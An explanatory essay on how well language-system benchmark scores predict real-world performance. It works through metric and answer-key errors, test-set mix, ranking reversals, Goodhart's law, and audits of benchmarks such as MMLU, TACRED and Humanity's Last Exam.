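# Do benchmark scores predict how language systems perform in real use?

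## What a benchmark score is and what it is taken to predict

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with an answer key and a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language systems, which include speech recognisers, translators, chatbots and agents that write software. People outside research use the scores too. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that technology executives quote them to shareholders, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) observes that they shape decisions about which models to adopt.

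People who use a score this way treat it as a forecast of how a system will perform with their own documents, customers or code, none of which are in the test set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, finds that existing evaluation methods do not reliably reflect how systems perform in real-world use.

Benchmarking took its modern form in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. For years DARPA had funded researchers who made grand promises about translation and object recognition, and it had no good way to tell whether they were making progress. It responded with the Common Task Framework, in which all entrants work on one concrete problem, build their systems with the same data, and are scored on data that none of them has seen.

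### How a score is made

To produce a score, a developer runs the system on every stored input and applies a metric, the rule that computes a number from the outputs and the answer key. The result is called an offline score because no live users take part. It is usually an average over the test items, and strictly speaking it describes only those items.

Exact match is the simplest metric. If the answer key for "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" is "George Eliot", an output earns a point only if it is that exact string, so "Mary Ann Evans", the author's real name, earns nothing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact match and 40.7% used no other metric.

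F1 suits tasks with several right answers per input, such as entity extraction, where a system marks the people, places and organisations in a text. For the sentence "Maria Lopez left Siemens in Munich for Nokia", the answer key lists four entities. If a system returns Maria Lopez as a person, Siemens as an organisation and Nokia as a place, two of its three answers are right, so its precision is 2/3. It has found two of the four entities, so its recall is 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.57 here.

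In speech recognition, word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. If a caller says "please cancel my order for two lamps" and the transcript reads "please cancel the order for lamps", there is one substitution and one deletion in seven words, an error rate of 29%. Losing "two" counts the same as turning "my" into "the", though only the lost number is likely to cause the shop a problem.

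BLEU, long the standard metric in machine translation, measures how many sequences of one to four words a system's translations share with human reference translations, and it penalises output that is too short. Against the reference "the train was late", the output "the train was delayed" matches on three of its four words, two of its three pairs and one of its two triples, but not on the full run of four, so it loses credit despite being a good translation. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* (Ruder, 2021) cites a count in which 82% of machine translation papers from 2019 and 2020 relied on BLEU alone, although researchers had proposed 108 alternatives over the previous decade.

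For code, the answer key is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code and check its output. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list. The tests run it on a few lists and compare the results with the correct medians. A function that fails on lists of even length will still pass if every test list has an odd length. The benchmark score is the share of tasks whose tests all pass.

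When string matching or a test can't grade an answer, developers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge might read a customer's complaint and a chatbot's reply, then grade the reply from 1 to 10 for accuracy and courtesy. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used model judges, and 3.1% used no other metric.

Ruder cites a distinction by the linguist Mark Liberman that helps explain why people accept such rough rules. A metric that guides decades of research can be crude as long as it points towards the distant goal, but a metric for a product has to reflect which mistakes its users can tolerate. Many systems have since become products, but people still evaluate them with the research metrics.

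### Four levels of performance

The metric's score captures only one of four levels of performance. An insurer that wants software to pull names, dates and sums out of claims letters could measure performance at any of the four.

| Level | What it measures | The insurer's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Metric's score | Agreement with the answer key on the test set | F1 on 1,000 stored letters |
| 2. Careful judgement | What competent people would say of the same outputs | Share of those same extractions that an experienced claims handler accepts |
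| 3. Live correctness | How often outputs are right on what users actually send | Share of correct extractions from this month's letters |
| 4. Outcome measure | What the deployer or user cares about | Minutes per claim, mistaken payments |

Research designs differ in which of these they connect. To see how far the metric's score is from careful judgement, experts can audit the answer key for errors, or people can re-check outputs that the metric has already scored. Software maintainers do such a re-check when they review AI-written code that has passed its tests. Fresh test sets and new domains help show whether scores carry over from the test set to live inputs, though their makers usually keep the old metric and its mistakes. Correlation studies test whether the benchmark scores of many models line up with a result from outside the benchmark, which may be live correctness or an outcome.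 Randomised trials measure outcomes with recruited users, and A/B tests measure them with real users, each randomly assigned to one of two versions of a live system.

Errors at different steps can cancel. A strict metric that rejects good extractions lowers the insurer's score, and a test set of unusually tidy letters raises it. The score may then match the system's accuracy on live letters by luck, and stop matching it when the letters change. Few evaluations would detect this. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% covered technical performance, 30% included any human-centred evaluation and only 15% combined the two.

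### Three forecasts

People use a benchmark score to make at least three predictions. The first is that a system that scores 90% on the test set will succeed about 90% of the time in use. The second is that if system A beats system B on the test, it will also beat B in use. The third is that a five-point gain on the benchmark will make the system better for users. Some invented numbers show how one of these predictions can hold while another fails.

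| System | Score on the test set | Correct in use |
|---|---|---|
| A, old version | 80% | 70% |
| A, new version | 85% | 75% |
| B | 82% | 78% |

Every test score here is higher than performance in use, by ten points for A and four for B, so the scores don't predict absolute performance. They do predict A's improvement, since its new version is five points better both on the test and in use. But a buyer who picks the new A over B because it scores 85 to B's 82 gets the worse product, since A scores 75 in use and B scores 78. The ranking can also be wrong when the absolute scores are nearly right. If two systems score 90% and 89% on the test but 89% and 90% in use, each test score is off by only one point, but the order is reversed.

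Choosing between suppliers requires predicting which system will do better, while deciding whether to let software work unsupervised requires predicting how well it will do. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. The interviewees were comfortable comparing models by score, but those in product and policy roles often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. This approach is sensible when a test may be too easy, though it will reject good systems whose scores are low because the metric is strict.

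Model rankings can be unreliable even within benchmark testing. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool over more than 20 benchmark suites and compared test items on the same subject. Models at the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could rank near the bottom on items that asked them to complete a passage. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) show that common evaluation methods can, with high probability, rank competing models in the wrong order, even when their performance differs greatly.

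A gain on a benchmark must be distinguishable from chance before it can predict a gain elsewhere, and this requires enough test items. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, estimate that a few thousand examples suffice to detect a rise from 80% to 81% accuracy, but that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Both rises cut the error rate by the same proportion, 5%, so a benchmark of fixed size gradually becomes less able to distinguish between systems as they improve.

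### Construct validity and predictive validity

AI researchers have borrowed terms from psychologists, who long ago met these problems with tests of intelligence and personality. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability the test is meant to measure, such as reasoning. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a result outside the benchmark. Bean and colleagues treat predictive validity as one aspect of construct validity. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates the two more sharply. It argues that researchers can test the forecast without first settling what the benchmark measures, and that good evidence that a model has some ability does not by itself show that a benchmark result will hold in practice. For example, a chatbot tutor bought by a school may be good at arithmetic and still not teach pupils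 anything.

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what is required for the most modest prediction, from a model's score on a test set to its performance on new items of the same kind. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them, and there must be enough of them, drawn independently from one fixed population. Live use rarely matches that population. Any broader inference needs further assumptions, so on this account validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. For example, engineers may use WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasting models, to track progress, but a policymaker who picks a model by its score also needs evidence that the scores reflect the consequences of decisions made with the forecasts.

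Benchmark papers seldom include a detailed argument for validity. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts coded the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, even by a loose standard that counted papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. A comparison with a more realistic setting, the review's closest measure of predictive validity, appeared in 31.2%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are a little uncertain because agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) on the 46 papers that two reviewers coded. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

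The same review examines GSM8K, a well-known set of school math problems scored by exact match. The reviewers judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, though contamination, the presence of test items in training data, has probably inflated scores over time. They are more wary of using the scores to measure logical reasoning, because a correct answer to a word problem is weaker evidence of that ability.

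Desai and colleagues tested labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Rankings on one popular test of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know about bias. It matters less to a buyer who only wants a forecast, because a mislabeled score that reflects general ability may still predict how a system will do at work.

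### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks have lasted because they are cheap and quick to run, with no need to recruit users or wait months for an outcome, and because anyone can repeat the test on a rival system. Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) add in *It Takes Two to Tango* that public benchmarks save practitioners from having to build their own test data and metrics.

Benchmarks have also settled arguments. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes DARPA's first speech recognition benchmark, in 1987, on which the most advanced AI could not beat supposedly dumb statistical methods. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and set off the deep learning boom.

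After systems had passed human scores on the main language benchmarks, Bowman and Dahl argued for repairing the benchmarks. They opposed a proposal from some colleagues to replace ordinary test sets with items chosen because a current model fails on them, since a new model could then rank first by making different mistakes rather than fewer. They asked for test sets that cover the full range of language in their domain, with reliable labels, enough items and no reward for social bias. If a benchmark fully covered that range, any clear improvement on it should carry over to other sound test data for the same task and domain. They conceded that nobody can prove in general that a benchmark measures the task it stands for.

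Hardt, whose new book on benchmarks prompted the Quanta article, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, test sets should be kept hidden. Researchers instead put them on the internet and competed over them for years, yet still made real progress. Hardt's essay attributes this to the stability of model rankings. Accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models largely does. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset they had made as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size, the models ranked in the same order.

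That record comes from image classifiers, and Hardt does not extend it to language models. Developers train language models on huge, barely filtered crawls of the web, so outsiders can't tell how much test-relevant data each model has seen, and a worse model may score higher because it saw more. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Rankings that combine many tasks have another weakness, which is that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models.

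## How wrong labels, strict metrics and unlike samples move a score

Simple arithmetic shows how far a score can be above or below performance in use. Suppose the insurer's software classifies each claims letter as urgent or routine. Its true accuracy, a, is the share of letters on which a careful expert would agree with it.

### Errors in the answer key

Some labels in the answer key will be wrong. If their share is e, the software can earn a point in two ways. It can sort a letter correctly when the label is also correct, which happens on a(1 − e) of the letters. It can also sort a letter wrongly when the label is wrong too. With only two categories, two wrong answers always match, so this adds (1 − a)e. As long as the software's errors are independent of the key's, the expected score is:

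observed score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a 2021 audit, estimated that 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. If the share of wrong labels, e, is 6%, a system with a true accuracy of 95% scores 89.6%, and one with 90% scores 85.2%. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.4. In general, label errors multiply the gap by 1 − 2e, which is 0.88 here. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove the same result for any two classifiers whose errors are independent of each other and of the labels.

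A flawless system would score only 94% against this answer key. If a system scores well above that, its developer should suspect that it has learned the key's mistakes, perhaps because the test items were in its training data.

When a task has many possible answers, a wrong output seldom matches a wrong label. If c is the chance that the two match, the second term becomes (1 − a)ec. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, c is 1/3. With free-form answers, c may be close to zero.

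| Possible answers | True 95% scores | True 90% scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 89.6% | 85.2% | 4.4 points |
| Four | 89.4% | 84.8% | 4.6 points |
| Very many | 89.3% | 84.6% | 4.7 points |

When questions have more answer options, scores fall slightly further, but the gap between systems shrinks less. If a tempting wrong answer fools both the annotator and the system, however, c is high regardless of the number of options.

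A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. The reliability of a comparison depends roughly on the number of test items times the square of the gap, so if the gap shrinks to 0.88 of its size, the test needs about 29% more items to stay equally reliable. For deciding which of two classifiers is better on a two-way task, Dorner and Hardt therefore advise spending the budget on one label each for more items, whereas benchmark makers often collect several labels per item and take a majority vote. They prove that single labels are the better choice when the budget is large enough.

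Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time and the budget covers 1,500 labels. With one label per item, the measured gap between two systems shrinks to 0.6 of its true size. With a majority vote of three, it shrinks only to 0.79, but the budget then covers just 500 items, and the smaller sample hurts the comparison more than the cleaner labels help. Single labels are therefore the better choice here for comparing systems, but not for estimating a system's accuracy. A system with a true accuracy of 90% would score 74% against single labels and 82% against majority votes, so a buyer who wants to know how often the system is right should still pay for clean labels.

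### Errors in the metric

Even with a perfect answer key, the metric can misjudge an output, as when exact match marks "Mary Ann Evans" wrong because the key has "George Eliot". This is a false rejection, and its rate, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that the metric marks as wrong. A false acceptance is the opposite mistake, and its rate, g, is the share of unacceptable outputs that the metric marks as right. The score counts the good outputs that survive plus the bad ones that slip through:

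observed score = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

Label noise on a two-way task is the special case in which f and g both equal e.

The score is too high when the bad outputs that the metric accepts outnumber the good ones it rejects, that is, when (1 − a)g is larger than af. This happens when true accuracy, a, is below g/(f + g). Above that threshold the score is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge model that rejects 10% of good outputs (f) and accepts 30% of bad ones (g), which puts the threshold at 75%. With this judge, a system that is right half the time scores 60% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so a 40-point improvement in accuracy raises the score by only 24 points.

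The same metric can overstate weak systems and understate strong ones, because better systems produce fewer bad outputs for it to wrongly accept and more good outputs for it to wrongly reject. Some metrics err almost entirely in one direction. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer but can reject correct ones, so its scores are usually too low. Unit tests that skip difficult cases accept faulty code, which raises scores. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, also describes a strong positive bias in language models that grade other models' outputs.

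If f and g are known, the calculation can be reversed with a = (score − g) ÷ (1 − f − g). For Lee and colleagues' judge, a score of 84% gives a = (0.84 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or 90%. To estimate f and g, evaluators need human judgements on a sample of outputs, and the estimates may not hold for other outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that scores can be biased or unstable when a judge model is more reliable on some parts of the test set than on others.

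### Test inputs unlike live inputs

The insurer's customers send some letters as clean typed files and others as messy, blurred photos of handwriting. Overall accuracy is an average over these types, weighted by how common each one is. If the software extracts 95% of the details correctly from clean letters and 70% from messy ones, its true accuracy on a test set that is 90% clean is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If half the letters in real use are messy, accuracy there is 82.5%. The whole ten-point drop comes from the mix of letters, because the software is equally accurate on each type in both places.

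A strict metric that rejects 8% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones would lower the offline score to 0.92 × 92.5% = 85.1%. That is within three points of the live figure, but only because the two errors offset each other. If the insurer then fixes the metric, the score rises to 92.5% and predicts live accuracy less well. If the insurer instead keeps the strict metric and messy letters grow to 80% of the post, live accuracy drops to 75% while the offline score stays at 85.1%.

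The mix can also change which system is best. A rival that scores 92% on clean letters and 80% on messy ones would lose on the test mix, with 90.8% against 92.5%, but win on the live mix, with 86% against 82.5%. It would score higher on any mix with more than about 23% messy letters. A buyer who has separate scores for each type can recompute the average with its own proportions, but the result is reliable only if the categories mean the same thing in the test set and in live use. If "messy" meant light smudges in the test set and means torn pages in the live post, the first system's 70% on messy letters won't apply.

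### When rankings survive

Many of these errors don't change how systems rank. If f and g are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, the expected score rises linearly with true accuracy, so a better system still has a higher expected score even though every score may be wrong. Changing the mix of inputs also doesn't affect which of two systems ranks higher if one is better on every type of input.

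Scoring errors can put systems in the wrong order when they favour one system. Suppose system A is right 90% of the time and gives terse answers in the answer key's format, so the metric rejects only 2% of its good answers. System B is right 93% of the time but writes full sentences, and the metric rejects 8% of its good answers. With no false acceptances, A scores 88.2% and B scores 85.6%. Judge models can also be biased towards certain styles. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* lists biases towards longer outputs and towards outputs from the judge's own model family.

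Errors in the answer key can have the same effect. If system A alone is right on 6% of the items in a two-way task, and system B alone is right on 4%, A is truly two points better. If the key is equally accurate on both groups of items, A is still expected to score higher. But if the key is right on only 75% of the items where A alone is right, and on 95% of those where B alone is right, B comes out 0.6 points ahead. Dorner and Hardt show that such a reversal requires the labels to be less accurate where the better system is right. They expect this to be unusual, because items the better system gets wrong tend to be hard for annotators too. It can happen, for example, if the worse system trained on part of the test set.

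A weak judge can reverse a ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a judge model whose answers serve as the key for a task with two possible answers per item. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 items, and three better systems are right on those 80 plus another 5, 10 or 15. The systems differ only on items that the judge gets wrong, where right answers are marked wrong and wrong answers are marked right. The system with 85 right answers therefore scores 95, the one with 90 scores 90, and the one with 95 scores 85.

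Dorner and colleagues also tried a less extreme, more realistic case. They used answers from Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, as the answer key for ranking the ten best models on that test in July 2024. The order changed a great deal but did not reverse completely.

Developers often defend a judge model by reporting how often it agrees with human experts, but Dorner and colleagues show that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct rankings. If the judge agrees with the experts on a share r of outputs, its errors could raise one system's score by 1 − r and lower another's by the same amount. Without further assumptions, only systems whose scores differ by more than 2(1 − r) are sure to be ranked correctly. At 95% agreement, that gap is ten points, while leading models often differ by one or two. This is the worst case. A judge whose errors fall evenly across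 systems will do much better, but an evaluator can't tell from the agreement rate alone how the errors are distributed.

Scores near the maximum are especially unreliable. With the earlier two-way key, in which 6% of the labels are wrong, a system that is truly right 99% of the time scores 93.1%, and about 86% of its apparent failures are mistakes in the key. A system that is truly right 98% of the time, but whose errors all match the key's, scores 96% and ranks first. When systems differ by only a point in true accuracy, their order can depend mainly on how they answer the mislabelled items.

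*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* tested how common label errors have to be before they affect the choice of model. The researchers gradually removed correctly labelled images from two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so that mislabelled images made up a growing share. They then compared each model's accuracy on the original labels with its accuracy on corrected ones. They concluded that when label errors are common, people who choose a model by its accuracy on the original labels are more likely to deploy one that isn't the best.

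### Why the top score is usually too high

A score on a finite test set is partly luck, and the top-scoring system has probably had more good luck than the others. Suppose ten systems each have a true accuracy of 80% and take a test of 500 items. Their scores will typically differ from 80% by about 1.8 points. If their luck is independent, the best of the ten will score about 82.8% on average, and the best of a hundred about 84.5%. On new items, the winner's score will fall back towards 80%. Real systems find many of the same items hard, so they share some of their luck and the top score is usually less inflated.

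The same thing happens inside a company. If the insurer tries ten prompts on the same 500 letters and reports the best result, that result is too high, even if nobody cheated and no test item was in the training data. The remedy is to score the best prompt again on letters that weren't used to choose it.

Finding the best system is easier than measuring how good it is. Dorner and Hardt derive an upper bound on the chance that a benchmark ranks the wrong system first. The bound grows in proportion to the number of rivals but shrinks exponentially with the number of test items. Suppose the best system leads every rival by five points on a task with two possible answers, and 6% of the labels are wrong. By their simplest formula, about 5,500 items are enough to pick it out from ten rivals with 95% confidence, and about 7,900 are enough for a hundred rivals. They also derive a tighter bound, under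 which fewer items are enough.

Developers who see their scores and try again can tune their systems to the quirks of a particular test set. Dorner and Hardt cite a proposal to limit this by revealing a new score only when it is substantially better than the previous best. Developers then don't see small gains that come from luck, so they have less feedback to tune their systems to.

### Goodhart's law

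Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. In its summary of Hardt's book, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems applies the law to benchmarks to warn about what competition does to statistical measures. A developer can raise a score by increasing true accuracy, or by changing f, g or the kinds of input on which the system does well.

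Suppose a customer service chatbot gives good answers 80% of the time, and its judge model fails 10% of good answers (f) and passes 20% of bad ones (g). The chatbot scores 76%. If the developer trains it against the judge until half of its bad answers pass, perhaps because they are long and confident, the score rises to 82%. Teaching the chatbot to phrase its good answers as the judge prefers could raise the score by about as much, by cutting f to 2%. The chatbot doesn't give more good answers in either case. The first approach also makes bad answers harder to spot, which may leave customers worse off.

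The test mix can similarly tempt a supplier to make changes that raise test accuracy but lower live accuracy. The insurer's supplier could raise accuracy on clean letters from 95% to 97% and let accuracy on messy ones fall from 70% to 60%. True accuracy on the test mix would rise from 92.5% to 93.3%, while live accuracy would drop from 82.5% to 78.5%.

In both examples the benchmark was a fair guide until the developer optimised for it. So a correlation between scores and usefulness among past systems is weak evidence about a system trained to score well. The damage varies in practice. Dorner and Hardt point to a rebuilt ImageNet test set, on which classifiers scored lower than on the original but ranked in nearly the same order, despite years of competition on the original.

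### Right once and right every time

Average accuracy also doesn't show how a system's errors combine. Suppose the insurer lets an agent handle a whole claim, which takes 50 steps, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes about 60% of claims correctly (0.99^50). Raising its accuracy per step to 99.8%, which would look like a trivial gain on a leaderboard, would increase that to about 90%.

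Real errors aren't independent. An agent may notice a mistake and fix it, or one misread policy number may spoil every later step. The distribution of errors matters even for single questions. Take two systems that both average 90%. The first has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, while the second always gets the same 90% of questions right and the rest wrong. If each question comes up four times, the first system answers all four correctly on only 66% of the questions, while the second does so on 90%. A business could keep the second system away from the questions it fails on, but it can't do this with the first, which may fail on any question.

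Google DeepMind released a benchmark for this kind of consistency on November 24, 2026. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 easy questions, which are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Under the strictest scoring rule, a model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly on every run.

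Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they passed every family when the scoring allowed retries. Under the strict rule, they passed only 80.5% to 92.4% of families, averaging 85.8%. The gap between the lenient and strict results ranged from 7.6 points for the steadiest model to 80.1 points for the least steady. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

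These results also suggest that errors cluster. If a model answered four variants twice each, with a 97% chance of getting each answer right and independent errors, it would get all eight right only 78% of the time. The leading models did better than that under a rule at least as demanding, so their errors must be concentrated in particular families of variants.

The exam is a poor guide to how often models fail on everyday questions. Its makers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Models should therefore fail less often on ordinary easy questions. Selecting questions that models got wrong resembles the method that Bowman and Dahl opposed, and it may put models that share the weaknesses of those five at a disadvantage.

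The results also depend on the mix of inputs. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 questions include images, and Kelly and colleagues trace 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. More reasoning time helped the models much less on image questions than on text. A company that sends its model only text could see a much smaller gap between the model's average accuracy and its consistency.

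## Audits of benchmark answer keys and tests

Researchers audit an answer key to find out how much of it is wrong. They have people work out the right answers to some or all of the benchmark's items, then compare these with the key. For a coding benchmark, engineers check whether the tests fail working programs or pass faulty ones. The researchers can then correct or remove the bad items and score the systems again.

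Careful checking is slow, so few auditors examine every item. Some draw a random sample, which lets them estimate the error rate of the whole benchmark. Others look only at items that seem suspicious, usually because models fail them. They find more errors per hour this way, but the error rate among suspicious items is weak evidence about the error rate among the rest.

### Early audits of standard datasets

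*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* covered ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged the least plausible ones. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a sample. If fewer than three of the five agreed with a label, the researchers counted it as wrong. On average across the test sets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors, and an estimated 3.3% or more of all labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw's sketches.

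Removing these errors left the order of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. The researchers then scored the models only on mislabelled images for which the workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large model, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had reproduced more of the errors in the answer key.

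The algorithm also missed many errors. Experts checked 1,000 ImageNet images that it had not flagged, one from each class, and judged 16% of the labels wrong. Unflagged images made up 89% of the set, so these errors add about 14 points to the 6% first reported, for a total of nearly 20%. In over half of the newly found cases, both the original label and another one fit the image, so the total depends partly on what counts as an error.

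In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) audited the labels in TACRED, a dataset for relation extraction. In this task, a system reads a sentence with two marked phrases and decides how they are related, for instance whether a person was born in a certain city. The researchers ran 49 models and selected every test example that at least half of them got wrong, plus a control group of examples that at least 39 models got right. Annotators with training in linguistics relabelled both groups, and a third annotator settled disagreements. The relabelling changed 49.9% of the labels in the hard group and 8.9% in the control group.

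The models' average F1 rose from 62.1 to 70.1 on the revised labels. Alt and colleagues also tested four models that had not been used to select the examples. Each gained seven or eight points, and their ranking stayed the same.

Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, objected that this sample was small and biased, and had crowd workers relabel all 106,264 sentences. They judged 23.9% of the original labels wrong, and average F1 rose by 14.3 points on the revised data. Some of that gain may come from an easier task, because they also redrew some of the categories. For example, they merged "subsidiary of" with "member of", since a single sentence seldom makes clear which applies. TACRED's creators had checked 300 random examples and found 6.7% wrong, so estimates for the same dataset vary widely with the choice of items, the judges and the definitions.

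Wrong answer keys also distort comparisons between systems and people. By 2023 the best systems outscored the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found errors in the key. According to the passage in one item, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the key's answer is "true". A careful human reader who answers "false" is marked wrong, while a system trained on similar items may have learned a pattern that produces the key's answer. Declerck and colleagues mostly collected examples, so their work doesn't establish how common such items are.

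### Exam questions and school maths

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and had 14 experts check all 5,700. The experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key listed that option. They found errors in more than 9% of the questions. After adjusting for the subjects' different sizes, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have errors. Because the sample was random, it included questions that models appeared to get right, so the estimate covers points wrongly awarded as well as points wrongly withheld.

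The error rate varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions contained an error. Some chemistry questions had been copied incorrectly, so part of the question became option A and the original option D was lost. Many law questions were based on United States law but left out the jurisdiction.

Gema and colleagues rescored ten leading models on five of the MMLU subjects with the most flawed questions. In virology, removing those questions raised the models' scores from 55–60% to 86–93%, and Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to joint first. The change in rank is less dramatic than it looks because the old rank is among all the models on a public leaderboard, while the new one is among only these ten. Also, only 43 sound virology questions remained, so about three questions separated the best of the ten from the worst. The effect on the overall MMLU ranking is unknown.

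When models reach about 95% on a benchmark, developers often attribute the remaining failures to errors in the answer key and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They ran several leading models on questions from fifteen older benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete questions. Of 300 GSM8K problems, they relabelled one and removed 26, including one that began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty.

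For most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions or labels explained more than half of the models' apparent failures. The other failures were real, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model available in January 2025 got every question right. One question quoted someone who had stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asked what "it" was. The answer was the coffee, but most models chose the pen. A developer who dismissed the last 5% as noise would have missed this mistake. Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as a lower bound, since they did not inspect questions on which every model agreed with the key.

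### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, created by a group led by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), contributors tried their questions on leading models, and only questions that the models failed went on to human review. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions.

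A filter that removes questions models answer correctly easily lets through questions with wrong keys, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models know the right answer to 80% of the questions. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and almost none of the 50 flawed ones. The share of flawed questions rises from 5% to about 21%, and human reviewers have to catch the remaining errors.

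FutureHouse, a research organisation, combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that were misleading or conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The benchmark's makers then reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. They estimated that experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of them, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

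Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, checked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The 73% not approved unchanged were not necessarily wrong, because some repairs changed only the explanation, which has no effect on scores, and the uncertain questions may be sound.

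The seven models in the results table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points overall on the repaired benchmark, and none overtook another. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, they gained 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 38 points on those questions and 10 overall, which implies that about a quarter of the scored questions had changed. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first.

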